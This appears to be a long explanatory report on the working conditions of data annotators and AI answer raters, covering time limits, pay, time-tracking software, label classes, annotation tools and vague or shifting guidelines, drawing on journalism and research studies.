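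To see how such limits affect fact-checking, suppose a rater spends two minutes reading a 500-word answer with ten facts to check, and one minute filling in the rating.

| Time for the task | Left for checking | Per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 162 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |

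Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 removes more than half the checking time, because reading and form-filling take as long as before. At five minutes, the rater can look up one or two facts properly and has to guess at the rest. Under the three-minute limit from 2023, the rater would have no time to check an answer of this length.

The pressure to go faster came partly from competition for contracts. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of all the Google rating projects warned, "You better get your times down or you won’t have a job", because the firm had not yet won the project and the raters' speed would help it do so.

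Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said in an interview with the media organisation More Perfect Union that managers also told raters to save time by "just ask[ing] Gemini" instead of doing their own research, and to be done in five minutes. Gemini is the Google model whose answers the raters were supposed to improve. If it has learned something false, asking it again will often produce the same mistake, so the rater's approval is little evidence that the answer is correct.

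Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* (2025), which summarises the Guardian's article, reports that GlobalLogic pays $16 to $21 an hour. One rater, under pressure to work faster, had to handle answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and pictured someone googling the disease in a car after a diagnosis. Google replied that outside feedback from raters helps it measure how well its systems work, but does not directly affect its models. Android Authority reported an earlier statement in which the company said that the ratings are a helpful data point in aggregate, and that raters also comment on style and format.

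Google's reply makes it seem less likely that one hurried rating will put a false sentence about chemotherapy in front of a patient. But Google also told Bloomberg in 2023 that its rating scale was meant to provide "more precise feedback to improve these models", so the ratings do affect the product in some way. Combining many ratings will cancel out random slips, such as a rater clicking 4 instead of 3, but not a mistake that the time limit pushes everyone towards, such as giving full marks to a confident answer that nobody had time to check.

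### Expert projects at short notice

Professionals usually get longer limits, measured in hours instead of minutes. For *You Could Be Next*, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, a retail specialist, had to invent requests that an AI model would fail at. Her limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half.

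A few days after cancelling Katya's first project, Mercor offered her another. The introductory video call was to begin 45 minutes after she signed the contract, at half past six on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. On this project, the time pressure began before workers had a task to do. Managers announced in the chat channel that new tasks were coming in half an hour. Everyone dropped what they were doing and hurried to claim them while a progress bar showed how many were left. Katya learned to leave the dinner table when she heard the notification.

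Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but she now also had to write questions the model would get wrong. She had the same time per task and earned $8 an hour less. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell. Targets also rose at the Indian firms, but annotators' salaries did not fall at the same time.

Mercor requires contractors on these projects to record their time with a program called Insightful, starting and stopping its timer as they work. The program may take screenshots to confirm that they are working. Mercor reviews the logs each week and can deduct hours for reasons such as screenshots that show no activity, a timer left running, or the use of AI where a project forbids it. Mercor says that it pays for legitimate recorded time by default, and that a human reviewer looks at the evidence before it withholds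 any pay. This protects contractors better than a task that simply expires.

But a program that tracks typing can record reading and thinking as inactivity. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's account, got a message asking whether he was still working whenever he went several minutes without typing. Mercor promised to pay for recorded time, but Chris was afraid of recording too much. He saw people mention in the chat channel that a difficult task had run over, and then disappear from the project the next day. He began to switch off Insightful while he read the instructions. If he reached the time limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay.

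An advertised rate is then a poor guide to effective pay. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor listed pay of at least $45 an hour. At that rate, someone who records three and a half hours for a task but spends five earns $31.50 per hour worked. Someone who still needs the original eight hours earns under $20. As with unrecorded hours at Sama, the logged times will also make the shorter limit look realistic.

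Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects treat finishing very quickly as one sign that a contractor has used AI, along with repetitive wording and certain punctuation habits. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue, which gives fast but honest workers some protection. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said it immediately removes anyone it has confirmed used AI to complete a task. The retail specialist turned to AI after her limit had fallen to three and a half hours, so shorter limits may lead to more of this cheating.

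Projects can end as abruptly as they begin. Salomons learned from an automated email in the middle of the night that his was over. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes, in an extract published by Longreads, that between February and April 2026 she was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms". Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. Mimi, another screenwriter in Dzieza's account, heard for five weeks that her project was about to restart. When it did, it had more requirements and less time per task.

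Some contractors do well out of this arrangement. Those quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) call the pay at Mercor excellent. A high rate can easily make up for some unpaid hours and idle weeks. At $100 an hour, a contractor paid for only half the time the work takes still earns more than three times the median wage in the American survey.

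Annotators on lower rates have less money to spare. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that Musen, a project for Meta, was over because its scope had changed. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the company soon offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Futurism's *Short Changed* (2025) puts Musen's workforce at about 5,000 at its peak and describes Nova as extremely similar. One contractor said managers had kept stressing that the client was happy and that the project would run until the end of the year. Mercor justified the lower rate by offering steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who spent a quarter of their time on Musen waiting without pay effectively earned $15.75 an hour, so steadier work could make up for the lower rate. But anyone who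 had spent less than about 24 percent of their time waiting would earn less per hour on Nova, even if it never ran out of tasks.

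## What do simple tools and a short list of classes do to the work?

How much an annotator can do in 71 or 101 seconds depends on what the client wants to know about each photograph. Marking whether it contains a pedestrian takes one click, while tracing every pedestrian, vehicle and tree takes hundreds. A short list of classes also means fewer decisions, because an annotator whose only choice is "vehicle" never has to decide whether a pick-up is a car or a truck.

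In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), several people at both of the annotation companies studied said their work was easier with clear instructions, a fairly simple platform and fewer classes. Otherwise they tended to feel overwhelmed, especially when deadlines were short. The study draws on several weeks of fieldwork at the two companies in mid-2019 and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. The company in Buenos Aires had about 200 data workers in its office, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture.

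### Why clients and firms prefer them

A firm that has to put hundreds of people on a project at short notice needs work that newcomers can learn fast. Most companies in the study by Wang and colleagues trained recruits for two weeks, then spent a few days preparing them for each new project. Some skipped the project preparation to impress a client with their speed, and people who joined a project halfway learned by sitting next to a colleague. A newcomer can learn to draw boxes and use five classes that way, but probably not fifty classes.

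Annotators are also easy to replace because the work takes two weeks to learn. One annotator said companies prefer to hire newcomers for long projects because experienced annotators expect more pay.

Boxes and short class lists are easy to count and check. A script can find a missing box or an empty field, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the boxes fit tightly. In the Indian firms, one reviewer typically handled the work of four or five annotators and had to check every attribute in every file. An attribute is an extra detail about an object, such as whether a car is parked, and each one the client adds means another decision for the annotator and another check for the reviewer.

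The Buenos Aires company tried to simplify a job even further. A large potential client had given several firms the same trial task of counting and classifying the vehicles in videos of a petrol station. The company's team worked much faster when each annotator counted only one class of vehicle. But then nobody was checking the counts, and Nati, a quality analyst, said the client would not pay for a second count.

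### What annotators gain and lose

Annotators get a first job that requires no experience. One told Wang and colleagues that the work was easy and "without any stress". Others found it dull, and one said a sixth-grader could do it with some training.

All 25 annotators in that study had degrees, mostly in engineering or technology. Employers commonly tested applicants' programming skills, although none of the 25 ever had to write code as an annotator. More than half had expected annotation to lead to an engineering job in AI. Only one had moved into data science, because of online courses rather than his annotation work.

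Annotators' skills helped them get through the next project. One annotator explained that anyone who knows the few standard techniques, such as drawing boxes or polygons, can switch projects without much trouble. Knowing a particular interface is less useful, because the next client may have a different one. Pixel-level labelling adds to an annotator's skills, but practising it is risky when the target is the same as for boxes.

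Simple tools only partly explain the monotony. Some companies moved people between projects every few months, and those annotators spoke fondly of the variety. One enjoyed a video project because she got to see snow.

### From a yes or no to every pixel

The type of label largely determines how much manual work a photograph needs. Suppose a street scene contains 16 people and vehicles, and an annotator makes one mouse action a second.

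| Label | What the annotator does | Mouse actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Clicks once to say whether there is a pedestrian | 1 | 1 second |
| Boxes | Sets two corners and a class for each of the 16 | 48 | 48 seconds |
| Polygons | Sets 20 corners and a class for each of the 16 | 336 | 5.6 minutes |
| Every pixel | Draws the same 16 polygons, then outlines 14 areas of road, sky, trees and buildings with 50 corners each | 1,050 | 17.5 minutes |

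The number of corners in the table is invented, and the times leave out looking and thinking. The table allows three seconds per box, half the six seconds that an Indian manager called the industry standard. Even so, it shows that the drawing alone takes seven times as long for polygons as for boxes, which is why a client can't switch to polygons and keep the same deadline.

The Sofia company drew polygons on photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. Eva, the company's founder, believed the client was building an app for insurance claims. The annotator picked the damaged part, such as a door or a tyre, from a sidebar, traced the damage, and then chose its type and severity. Tracing was very slow. Drawing a box would have been quicker but would have included a lot of undamaged paint. Eva said it was also hard to decide exactly where a scratch or dent should go and how serious it was.

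Some labels take few clicks but a lot of thought. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025), three annotators read tweets and identified the main propaganda technique in each. They only had to choose a broad group and then one technique, but each tweet took them 152 seconds on average. Many tweets used several techniques, so the annotators also had to decide which was the most important.

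In *CQA-Eval* (2025), raters needed 239 seconds to judge an answer to a medical question as a whole and 460 seconds to judge it in finer detail. With an AET of five minutes, a rater could finish the first task but not the second. When raters judged only three sentences from each answer, they took about as long as they had for whole answers, and they agreed with each other as much as they had on the full detailed version.

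### More classes, less agreement

For their 2011 review, *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, Bayerl and Paul pooled 346 agreement figures from 96 studies in which annotators identified the meanings of words, transcribed intonation or transcribed speech sounds. Agreement averaged 81 percent, and it tended to fall as the number of classes rose in all three kinds of work.

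The strength of this tendency is less clear. The paper gives the coefficient for the number of classes as −0.28 in the text but −0.09 in a table, apparently because the table swaps it with the coefficient for the number of annotators. The sample sizes fit the text better. The number of classes would account for about 8 percent of the variation in agreement if the coefficient were −0.28 and less than 1 percent if it were −0.09, so most of the variation has other causes either way.

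A longer list gives annotators more to remember and more pairs of classes to confuse. Five classes form 10 pairs, while eight form 28. Part of the fall in agreement, however, comes from fewer matches by chance. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two classes, but only one time in ten with ten classes. Bayerl and Paul could not separate the two effects, though they were sure that harder decisions caused at least some of the fall.

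In the propaganda study, Sahitaj and colleagues sorted 14 techniques into three broad groups and had 355 tweets labelled at both levels. At least two of the three annotators chose the same group for 88 percent of the tweets, but the same technique for only 48 percent. However, a shorter list also makes agreement by chance more likely. Three people picking at random from three groups would produce at least one matching pair 78 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for 14 techniques. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored 0.21 and the techniques 0.12. The short list helped, but the labels were inconsistent at both levels.

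More detail can also raise agreement. In *CQA-Eval*, when raters judged answers in finer detail, their agreement on medical correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, again on a chance-corrected scale, but their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A likely reason is that a rater can check a single sentence for errors, but can't easily tell whether it is relevant without the rest of the answer.

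The tool can make a long list of classes manageable. *ScienceExamCER* (2019) describes a set of science exam questions labelled with 601 classes, which the researchers thought too many for crowdworkers to learn. Their annotator removed unsuitable labels from words, which took a fraction of the time that choosing from all 601 would have taken. The tool also presented the questions by topic, so the annotator did not have to keep switching between subjects. When a second annotator redid 50 questions, the two agreed on 76 percent of the words.

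Practice may not make annotators agree more when the classes are hard to tell apart. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled techniques of social influence became significantly faster over the project. When they labelled the first items again at the end, their agreement had risen only from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose slightly among the experts but not among the others.

A longer list can still be worth the extra disagreement. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) worked with three collections of texts that have 7, 11 and 28 emotion classes. With 7 classes, an annotator has to label a mildly irritated comment "anger" or choose an even worse match. The list of 28 also offers "annoyance" and "disapproval". Niu and colleagues point out that high agreement may only mean that the labels have become less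 varied. Beck (2023) writes in *Quality aspects of annotated data* that extra options generally provide more information but put a greater burden on the annotator.

### Merging vans and trucks

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 vehicles and agree on 80. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, one of them chose "van" and the other "truck". The client then replaces both classes with "van or truck". Those 15 disagreements disappear and agreement rises to 95 percent, although neither annotator has looked at a vehicle again. If the client merged all the classes into "vehicle", agreement would reach 100 percent.

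A model can't learn the difference between a van and a truck from the merged labels, however many photographs it gets. That doesn't matter to a client who wants a car to brake for both, but it makes the labels useless to a client who wants to charge trucks a higher toll or warn them about a low bridge.

A client that keeps "van" and "truck" as separate classes can merge them later with a script in seconds, but splitting a merged class requires people to look at every vehicle again. For 15,000 vans and trucks at six seconds each, that takes 25 hours.

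It is therefore safer to merge classes after labelling. In *Extending an Event-type Ontology* (2023), two annotators judged whether Czech verbs belonged to suggested classes by answering "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no". The study reduced these to yes and no only to calculate agreement, so the hesitant answers remained available.

Merging classes afterwards saves the annotators no time, because they still have to make the finer decision. If the photographs are too blurred to tell a van from a truck, annotators will mostly be guessing between the two classes, and the client may as well merge them from the start.

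### One screen or two

Screen layout can change the labels even when the classes stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of one task. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One group saw both options on one screen and could tick either or both. The other groups saw the two questions on separate screens, in different orders.

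Annotators who used the single screen marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech and 51.6 percent as offensive, the lowest shares of any group. The highest shares were 33.5 and 59 percent. For hate speech, the difference is about 600 labels in every 9,000. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that some annotators may have ticked one option and moved on without considering the other, but the experiment couldn't test this.

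Models trained on the single-screen labels were also slightly worse at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77 percent compared with 79 to 80 percent for the other layouts. This is weak evidence against the single screen, since no layout was clearly best overall and there was no independent set of correct labels. Annotators who saw the two questions separately went through up to 100 screens instead of 50, and those who went through all their tweets twice may have become tired. The experiment covered only tweets, so the effect of layout on boxes and street scenes is unknown.

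Small differences in effort also affect whether people fix mistakes. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports an experiment in which annotators checked labels they believed came from an AI system. They corrected fewer labels when reporting an error also meant entering the right value. An annotator who can accept a box with one click but needs several to redraw it has a similar reason not to fix it.

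### Items that fit no class

In the petrol station project, the potential client left the choice of classes to the annotation company, which was unusual. The team in Buenos Aires began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They weren't sure whether an SUV was a car, or whether ambulances and police cars needed their own classes. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity", said Elisabeth, a reviewer. In the end, the team tried to guess what the client would value most.

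Adding a class solves the problem of an ambulance that fits no existing class, but it doesn't help with a vehicle so well hidden behind a petrol pump that nobody can tell what it is. Harvey and colleagues likewise treat ambiguity and impossibility as separate sources of bad labels that need different remedies. The "no class" label that Indian annotators used for leftover objects can hide this difference if they apply it to both vehicles.

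A "don't know" option lets annotators avoid picking a label they don't believe in. It may also tempt them to stop thinking at the first doubt, as Beck warned in the 2023 review, though annotators in one hate speech study chose it only about 2 percent of the time. At that rate, a batch of 50,000 items would leave the client with about 1,000 to review, a manageable number. Reviewing them is a good way to find out what the list of classes has missed.

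The Sofia company had no such option when it labelled faces in phone photographs for a local computer vision company. The client's short email told annotators to draw a box round each face and record the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The email listed the ethnicities as Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no "other", and no class that clearly covered people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from.

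Ali, who managed the project, was surprised that the researchers thought labeling ethnicity might be difficult. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he said. He recalled that nobody had asked him any questions about it, whereas the team in Buenos Aires had puzzled over how to label SUVs. A lack of questions from annotators is therefore poor evidence that the classes fit the data.

Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators come to see a client's classes as self-evident because they accept the client's authority to set them. Eva said that when in doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say". The interviews support this argument, but many of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English and some simplified their answers, so they may have had doubts they couldn't easily express to a researcher.

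There is a good case for letting the client decide. Whether an SUV counts as a car depends on what the model is for, and annotators often don't know that. If every team chose its own classes, the client couldn't combine their labels. Annotators may also welcome the guidance. Elisabeth was once sure of her interpretation until a client told her team it was wrong, and she felt the correction put them "back on track". Miceli and colleagues accept that the hierarchy guided annotators as well as limiting them, and that standard labels are not harmful in themselves.

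This argument is much stronger for vehicles than for faces. A client can decide that an SUV counts as a car for its purposes, but it can't decide a stranger's ethnicity by including Korean and Japanese in a list of classes. Miceli and colleagues recommend that clients record their instructions, their choice of platform and how they settled ambiguous cases. That record would at least let later users of the data see who chose the seven ethnicities.

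### When the tool gets in the way

Poor tools were one of the three main reasons annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues missed their targets, along with unclear instructions and low-quality images. Some tools crashed at random. Others did not allow the precision the client wanted, or produced format errors when annotators exported their finished images.

When a tool crashes, annotators can lose work as well as the time it takes to restart. Suppose an annotator with a target of 50 photographs an hour loses the last ten and waits three minutes for the tool to reopen. Redoing the ten takes 12 minutes at the target rate, so the crash takes up 15 minutes in total, enough time to annotate 12 or 13 photographs.

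One annotator described a tool that shifted the boxes out of place before it crashed. A script that looks for missing boxes would not detect this, so the firm relied on reviewers who knew about the fault. A reviewer who didn't know about it could easily have blamed the annotator, whose accuracy rate would have fallen.

Sometimes the guidelines required an attribute that the tool didn't offer. If annotators have to mark which pedestrians are partly hidden, but the menu has no option for this, they can't follow the rules, however careful they are. They have to either stop and report the problem or carry on and risk having the whole batch returned.

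Two annotators said that tools from first-time clients needed many updates and a lot of back and forth. Some tools let annotators report faults within the tool, but annotators mostly discussed faults in separate chat programs, where they posted screenshots of the problem. Annotators' suggestions for improving a tool rarely reached the client, but one led to a magnifying-glass button for enlarging small images.

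## Why do instructions leave annotators overwhelmed?

Annotators need to know what belongs in each class, even when they have a reliable tool and a short list of classes. When work goes wrong, they often blame the guidelines. For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues surveyed 363 professional annotators at five international companies and kept the answers of the 298 who passed two checks for careless replies. These annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their daily work, ahead of trouble concentrating (50 percent) and poor images or other data (45 percent). Blaming a client is easier than blaming oneself, but half the annotators also admitted to losing concentration.

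Guidelines can overwhelm annotators when they are too vague for the item on the screen or too long to remember. The client may also change them while annotators are working, or reject a batch for breaking a rule that it never wrote down. Fixing one problem can make another worse, because the obvious way to clarify a vague rule is to add more rules, which makes the guidelines longer.

### Too vague for the item on the screen

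One task on Remotasks was to label traffic-control directors, the people who wave cars through at roadworks. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes annotators wondering whether this included directors who were eating lunch on the pavement. The right answer may depend on whether the car has to obey the directors' signals or only avoid hitting them. Annotators rarely knew what they were training, and they could lose their place on the task if they guessed wrong.

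*Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) describes a hypothetical research group whose only instruction is that annotations should "represent a good output from a chatbot". The annotators don't know which chatbot the group has in mind or what it considers good, so even the most careful have to guess. Some might consult ChatGPT in good faith to see what a good answer looks like. The group could hire better annotators and still get inconsistent annotations, because the task is poorly specified.

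An accuracy target makes gaps in the rules more serious. A GlobalLogic rater in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had almost no training but were expected to reach 97 percent accuracy. Their guidance was a set of Google Docs that did not cover the range of AI answers they saw each day. Suppose the guidance has no rule for one answer in ten, and a rater guesses correctly on half of those. The rater will score 95 percent, even if every other rating is correct.

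In the union's survey of American raters, 50 percent found the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat unclear and 36 percent found them very unclear. The question was about performance standards, so the answers don't show how many labelling rules are vague. But raters who don't know how many mistakes they are allowed have reason to worry about every guess.

### Five items that break a one-line rule

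A client who wants software to recognise clothes in photographs might give annotators one rule, "label all clothing". Dzieza signed up for a task like this on Remotasks, where the client had already decided how to treat the following items.

| Item in the photograph | Why the one-line rule fails | What Remotasks wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A blouse reflected in a mirror | The real blouse may be in the picture too | Label it |
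| A dress in a magazine photograph | Nobody can wear a picture of a dress | Label it |
| An open suitcase full of clothes | The clothes are real, but nobody is wearing them | Don't label it |
| A towel wrapped round a bather | Someone is wearing it, but it is not a garment | Don't label it |
| A pair of tights | Most people would call them clothing | Don't label them |

A sensible person could easily get four of the five wrong. Dzieza failed on the magazine in the qualifying test, because he reasoned that a human cannot wear a photograph. A rewritten rule could settle all five:

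*Label every garment or shoe made for people to wear, including those on mannequins. Label reflections and printed photographs of real clothes too. Do not label tights, towels or clothes packed in an open suitcase. If no rule covers an item, mark it "unsure" and carry on.*

This version takes about ten seconds longer to read and prevents many wrong guesses. Adding reasons would improve it further. The mirror rule exists because a reflected shirt and a real one look the same to the model, so if annotators label one and skip the other, the model gets contradictory examples. An annotator who knows this can work out what to do with a shirt reflected in a shop window. Dzieza reports no reason for labelling leggings but not tights, so annotators had to remember the rule.

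The rewritten rule will soon need revising too. Remotasks wanted annotators to label costumes but not armour, so they can't tell whether to label a child's knight costume.

### Too long to remember

By the time Dzieza reached the paid work, the client had updated the clothing instructions so often that they filled 43 printed pages. The rules for shirts alone covered mannequins and whether a folded shirt counted. In an interview for Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, Dzieza said he had failed at the work "pretty completely".

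At 300 words a page, 43 pages come to 12,900 words, or just over an hour's reading at 200 words a minute. On a platform that pays by the task, this reading is unpaid. Some annotators told Dzieza that they had spent hours on instructions and unpaid training, only to do a dozen tasks before the project ended. If those tasks took an hour in total, an hour of unpaid reading would halve the annotator's hourly pay.

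Annotators have to keep going back to the manual, because nobody can remember 43 pages of exceptions. An annotator who has 71 seconds to label a photograph and looks up two rules, at 20 seconds each, has 31 seconds left. Annotators who rely on memory can therefore meet the hourly target more easily, even if they remember the rules wrongly.

Dzieza was a beginner, and someone who labelled clothes every day would learn the common rules within a few shifts. The rare rules are harder to learn, because an annotator may go weeks without seeing an item they apply to, such as a suit of armour.

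### Rules that change during the project

An AI fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often seemed thrown together, with "3-4 revisions back to back to back". The worker thought the changes had wasted hundreds of hours of paid and unpaid time, and guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of all bad or unusable work. Nobody has measured that share, but the guess fits what the professional annotators told Rädsch and colleagues.

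A former Scale AI employee told Dzieza that the rules start out fairly simple and are revised after the first thousand images come back, when the client's engineers notice cases they had not thought of and argue with each other about them. The result is a new list of things for annotators to label or leave alone.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues sat in on regular team meetings at Data Futures, where annotators heard about clients' new instructions and changes in priority. Such meetings let a whole team switch to a new rule at once, while people who work alone at home may have to notice for themselves that a document has changed.

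A new rule also means that finished work may need correcting. Suppose a team has labelled 20,000 street photographs without drawing boxes around reflections, and the client then decides to include them. If one photograph in 20 contains a reflection, 1,000 need another box. The existing labels don't show which 1,000, so someone has to look through all 20,000. At five seconds each, the search alone takes almost 28 hours. A firm with a deadline in two days has good reason to apply the rule only to new photographs, which leaves the client with a batch labelled under two different rules.

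### Dry grass and gravel

Some annotators learn of a rule only after breaking it. Wang and colleagues interviewed Indian annotators, one of whom had to label roadside grass. The client rejected the images his team delivered because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines had not mentioned.

The new rule was also hard to follow because dry grass and gravel can look much the same, depending on image quality. The annotator said he could tell them apart in summer pictures, when the grass was drier, but the team had to label images from every season.

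He also thought the distinction was pointless in some images. He explained that a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimetres away from any object it detects, so where a fence ran along the road, the car would never get near the grass or the gravel. His feedback changed nothing, and others attributed it to laziness. The client may have had a good reason for the rule, such as wanting the car to know where it could pull over, but if so, nobody told him.

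If the client returned 500 images and each needed another four minutes, the team would have 33 hours of rework that did not count towards its daily target. The late rule would also lower the annotators' accuracy rates if the firm recorded the missing gravel as their error.

Platform workers may not learn what the rule is even after a task is rejected. One person who had worked on several platforms told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that rejected tasks typically came back without an explanation, and asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer without that expertise had marked them down. Managers sometimes advised workers not to rely on an appeal and to raise their average by completing more good tasks, which may repair the score but doesn't clarify the disputed rule.

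### When there is no time to learn the rules

During training, annotators can find out what the guidelines leave open. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the traditional procedure. Several annotators label the same documents in a pilot, and the project team measures their agreement and rewrites the rules that caused trouble. Annotators who join later first label a small set with known correct answers. If they do badly, the team retrains them or, preferably, improves the guidelines.

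Indian firms that skipped project training to save time had newcomers watch a colleague. Newcomers learn the tool quickly this way, but they also learn the colleague's mistakes. If the colleague has misread a rule, such as the one on reflections, both will misread it in the same way, and comparing their labels won't reveal the mistake.

Skipping training can seem sensible on a short project. Three days of training for 20 annotators takes 420 hours, while annotating the whole batch of 50,000 photographs takes about 1,400 hours at 101 seconds each. To make up for those 420 hours on that batch alone, the training would have to prevent rework on almost 15,000 photographs. On a year-long project, the same three days are a small share of the work. Wang and colleagues call skipped training counterproductive, which is plausible for long projects, but they did not compare trained and untrained teams.

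Better guidelines could replace some of the training. One of the Indian annotators saw no need for training and wanted only detailed instructions and the right tools. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) similarly argues that if annotators need training to understand the guidelines, the guidelines are missing something that the project should add. This would help people who join partway through. Other knowledge is easier to pass on in person. One annotator found he made fewer mistakes if he looked through the whole folder first and then searched each image from one side to the other. The firm could add this to the manual, but that would make the manual longer.

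In the American survey, 36 percent of respondents called their training ineffective, 49 percent moderately effective and 15 percent highly effective. Forty-six percent received tasks they were not adequately trained for several times a week or more, and another 37 percent at least once a month. The survey's summary says 87 percent "regularly" get such tasks, apparently counting everyone who did not answer "never". The 46 percent figure better reflects how many annotators face the problem routinely. One Telus worker said the training covered only ordinary tasks, although the company tested raters every week. A rater at WeLocalize said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it.

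### Questions that travel up a hierarchy

An annotator who doesn't understand a rule can ask a colleague or the team lead. If neither knows, the question goes up to the client by the same route as a report of a faulty tool, and the answer comes back the same way. This spares the client hundreds of trivial questions, but it is slow when only the client knows the answer.

Suppose an annotator asks in the morning whether to box a woman's reflection in a shop window, and the client answers a day later. The 20 annotators have a seven-day deadline, so they label about 7,140 photographs in the meantime. If one in 20 contains a reflection, they have to guess how to label 357 photographs. If they guess wrong and each correction takes another 71 seconds, the corrections take seven hours, a full day's labelling for one person.

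The hourly target discourages annotators from asking questions. Writing a question and attaching a screenshot lowers that hour's count, while a wrong guess shows up only after the quality check. Raters working against a timer have even less time to wait for an answer. A Digitive contractor said that clarification often didn't come until raters were halfway through a task.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised answers to someone who knew the subject, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. This keeps tasks moving, but a rater who understands only the opening paragraph of an answer about drug doses can easily approve a dangerous figure further down.

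### Why clients can't write every rule in advance

Even experts with plenty of time need many attempts to write good rules. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on tutoring for which two experts wrote a codebook, a list of labels with rules for applying them. The experts then met weekly for six months to annotate transcripts, discuss their disagreements and revise the codebook. The paper also mentions literary scholars who spent two semesters on rules for recognising "acts of God" in fiction. If a client gives an outsourcing firm its first draft of the rules and a seven-day deadline, that draft will inevitably have gaps.

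Some needs appear only when engineers test the model. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber had programmed the car to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, but as Dzieza explains, it could not interpret someone walking a bike. A client that discovers a failure like this in testing should change its rules at once, even if annotators have to repeat a week's work, but it can still decide who pays for that week.

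Many clients, however, do little to find gaps in their instructions early. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 52 people who had ordered data work through online platforms, 38 of them for research and 14 for commercial products. Seventeen had learned to set up tasks from colleagues, 15 from articles and other material they found with a search engine, and seven by trial and error. Only three had received help from the company running the platform.

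Twelve of these clients made a rough guess at how long a task would take, nine asked people in their own lab to try it, and three ran a formal pilot with workers. Testing on lab colleagues is better than guessing, but colleagues already know what the project is for. They may fill a gap in the instructions without noticing, and finish faster than a stranger who has to work out what the client wants.

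Clients often blamed disappointing labels on "bad actors", workers who supposedly cheated or clicked at random. Some workers do, and clients have to protect themselves. But several clients checked answers against the majority, which can punish workers for a fault in the instructions. Suppose ten annotators are told to "label all clothing", and seven of them ignore a blouse reflected in a mirror. If the client accepts only the majority answer, it rejects the work of the three who labelled the blouse, even though Remotasks would have wanted it labelled.

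Rothschild and colleagues asked clients how they saw workers, not how they wrote instructions. Students did most of the interviews and recruited many participants through their own contacts. Of the 52 clients, 46 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study is therefore a better guide to how university researchers hire online than to how car companies instruct outsourcing firms.

### Pictures against longer text

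After their survey, Rädsch and colleagues tested what kind of instructions help. They had 156 annotators at four companies and 708 workers on Mechanical Turk outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Each company and the Mechanical Turk group labelled the same 234 images four times with each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 14,040 labelled images. No annotator saw more than one set, and the researchers answered no questions about the content.

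| Instructions | Slides | Words | Median change in severe errors from the set above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 7 | 168 | |
| Longer text | 10 | 446 | 0.4% more |
| Longer text with pictures | 16 | 961 | 33.9% fewer |

An error was severe if the annotator's outline did not overlap with the instrument at all, for instance because the annotator had missed it. The longer text added counterexamples and unusual cases, such as writing displayed across the image, but it made no clear difference. The version with pictures reduced severe errors in all five groups, by 14 to 52 percent. Most of the improvement came on difficult images. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures did not help them outline it more accurately.

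The pictures cut the odds of a severe error to 0.37 times the odds with the short text. An annotator who made such an error on one image in four with the short text would make one on about one in nine with the pictures.

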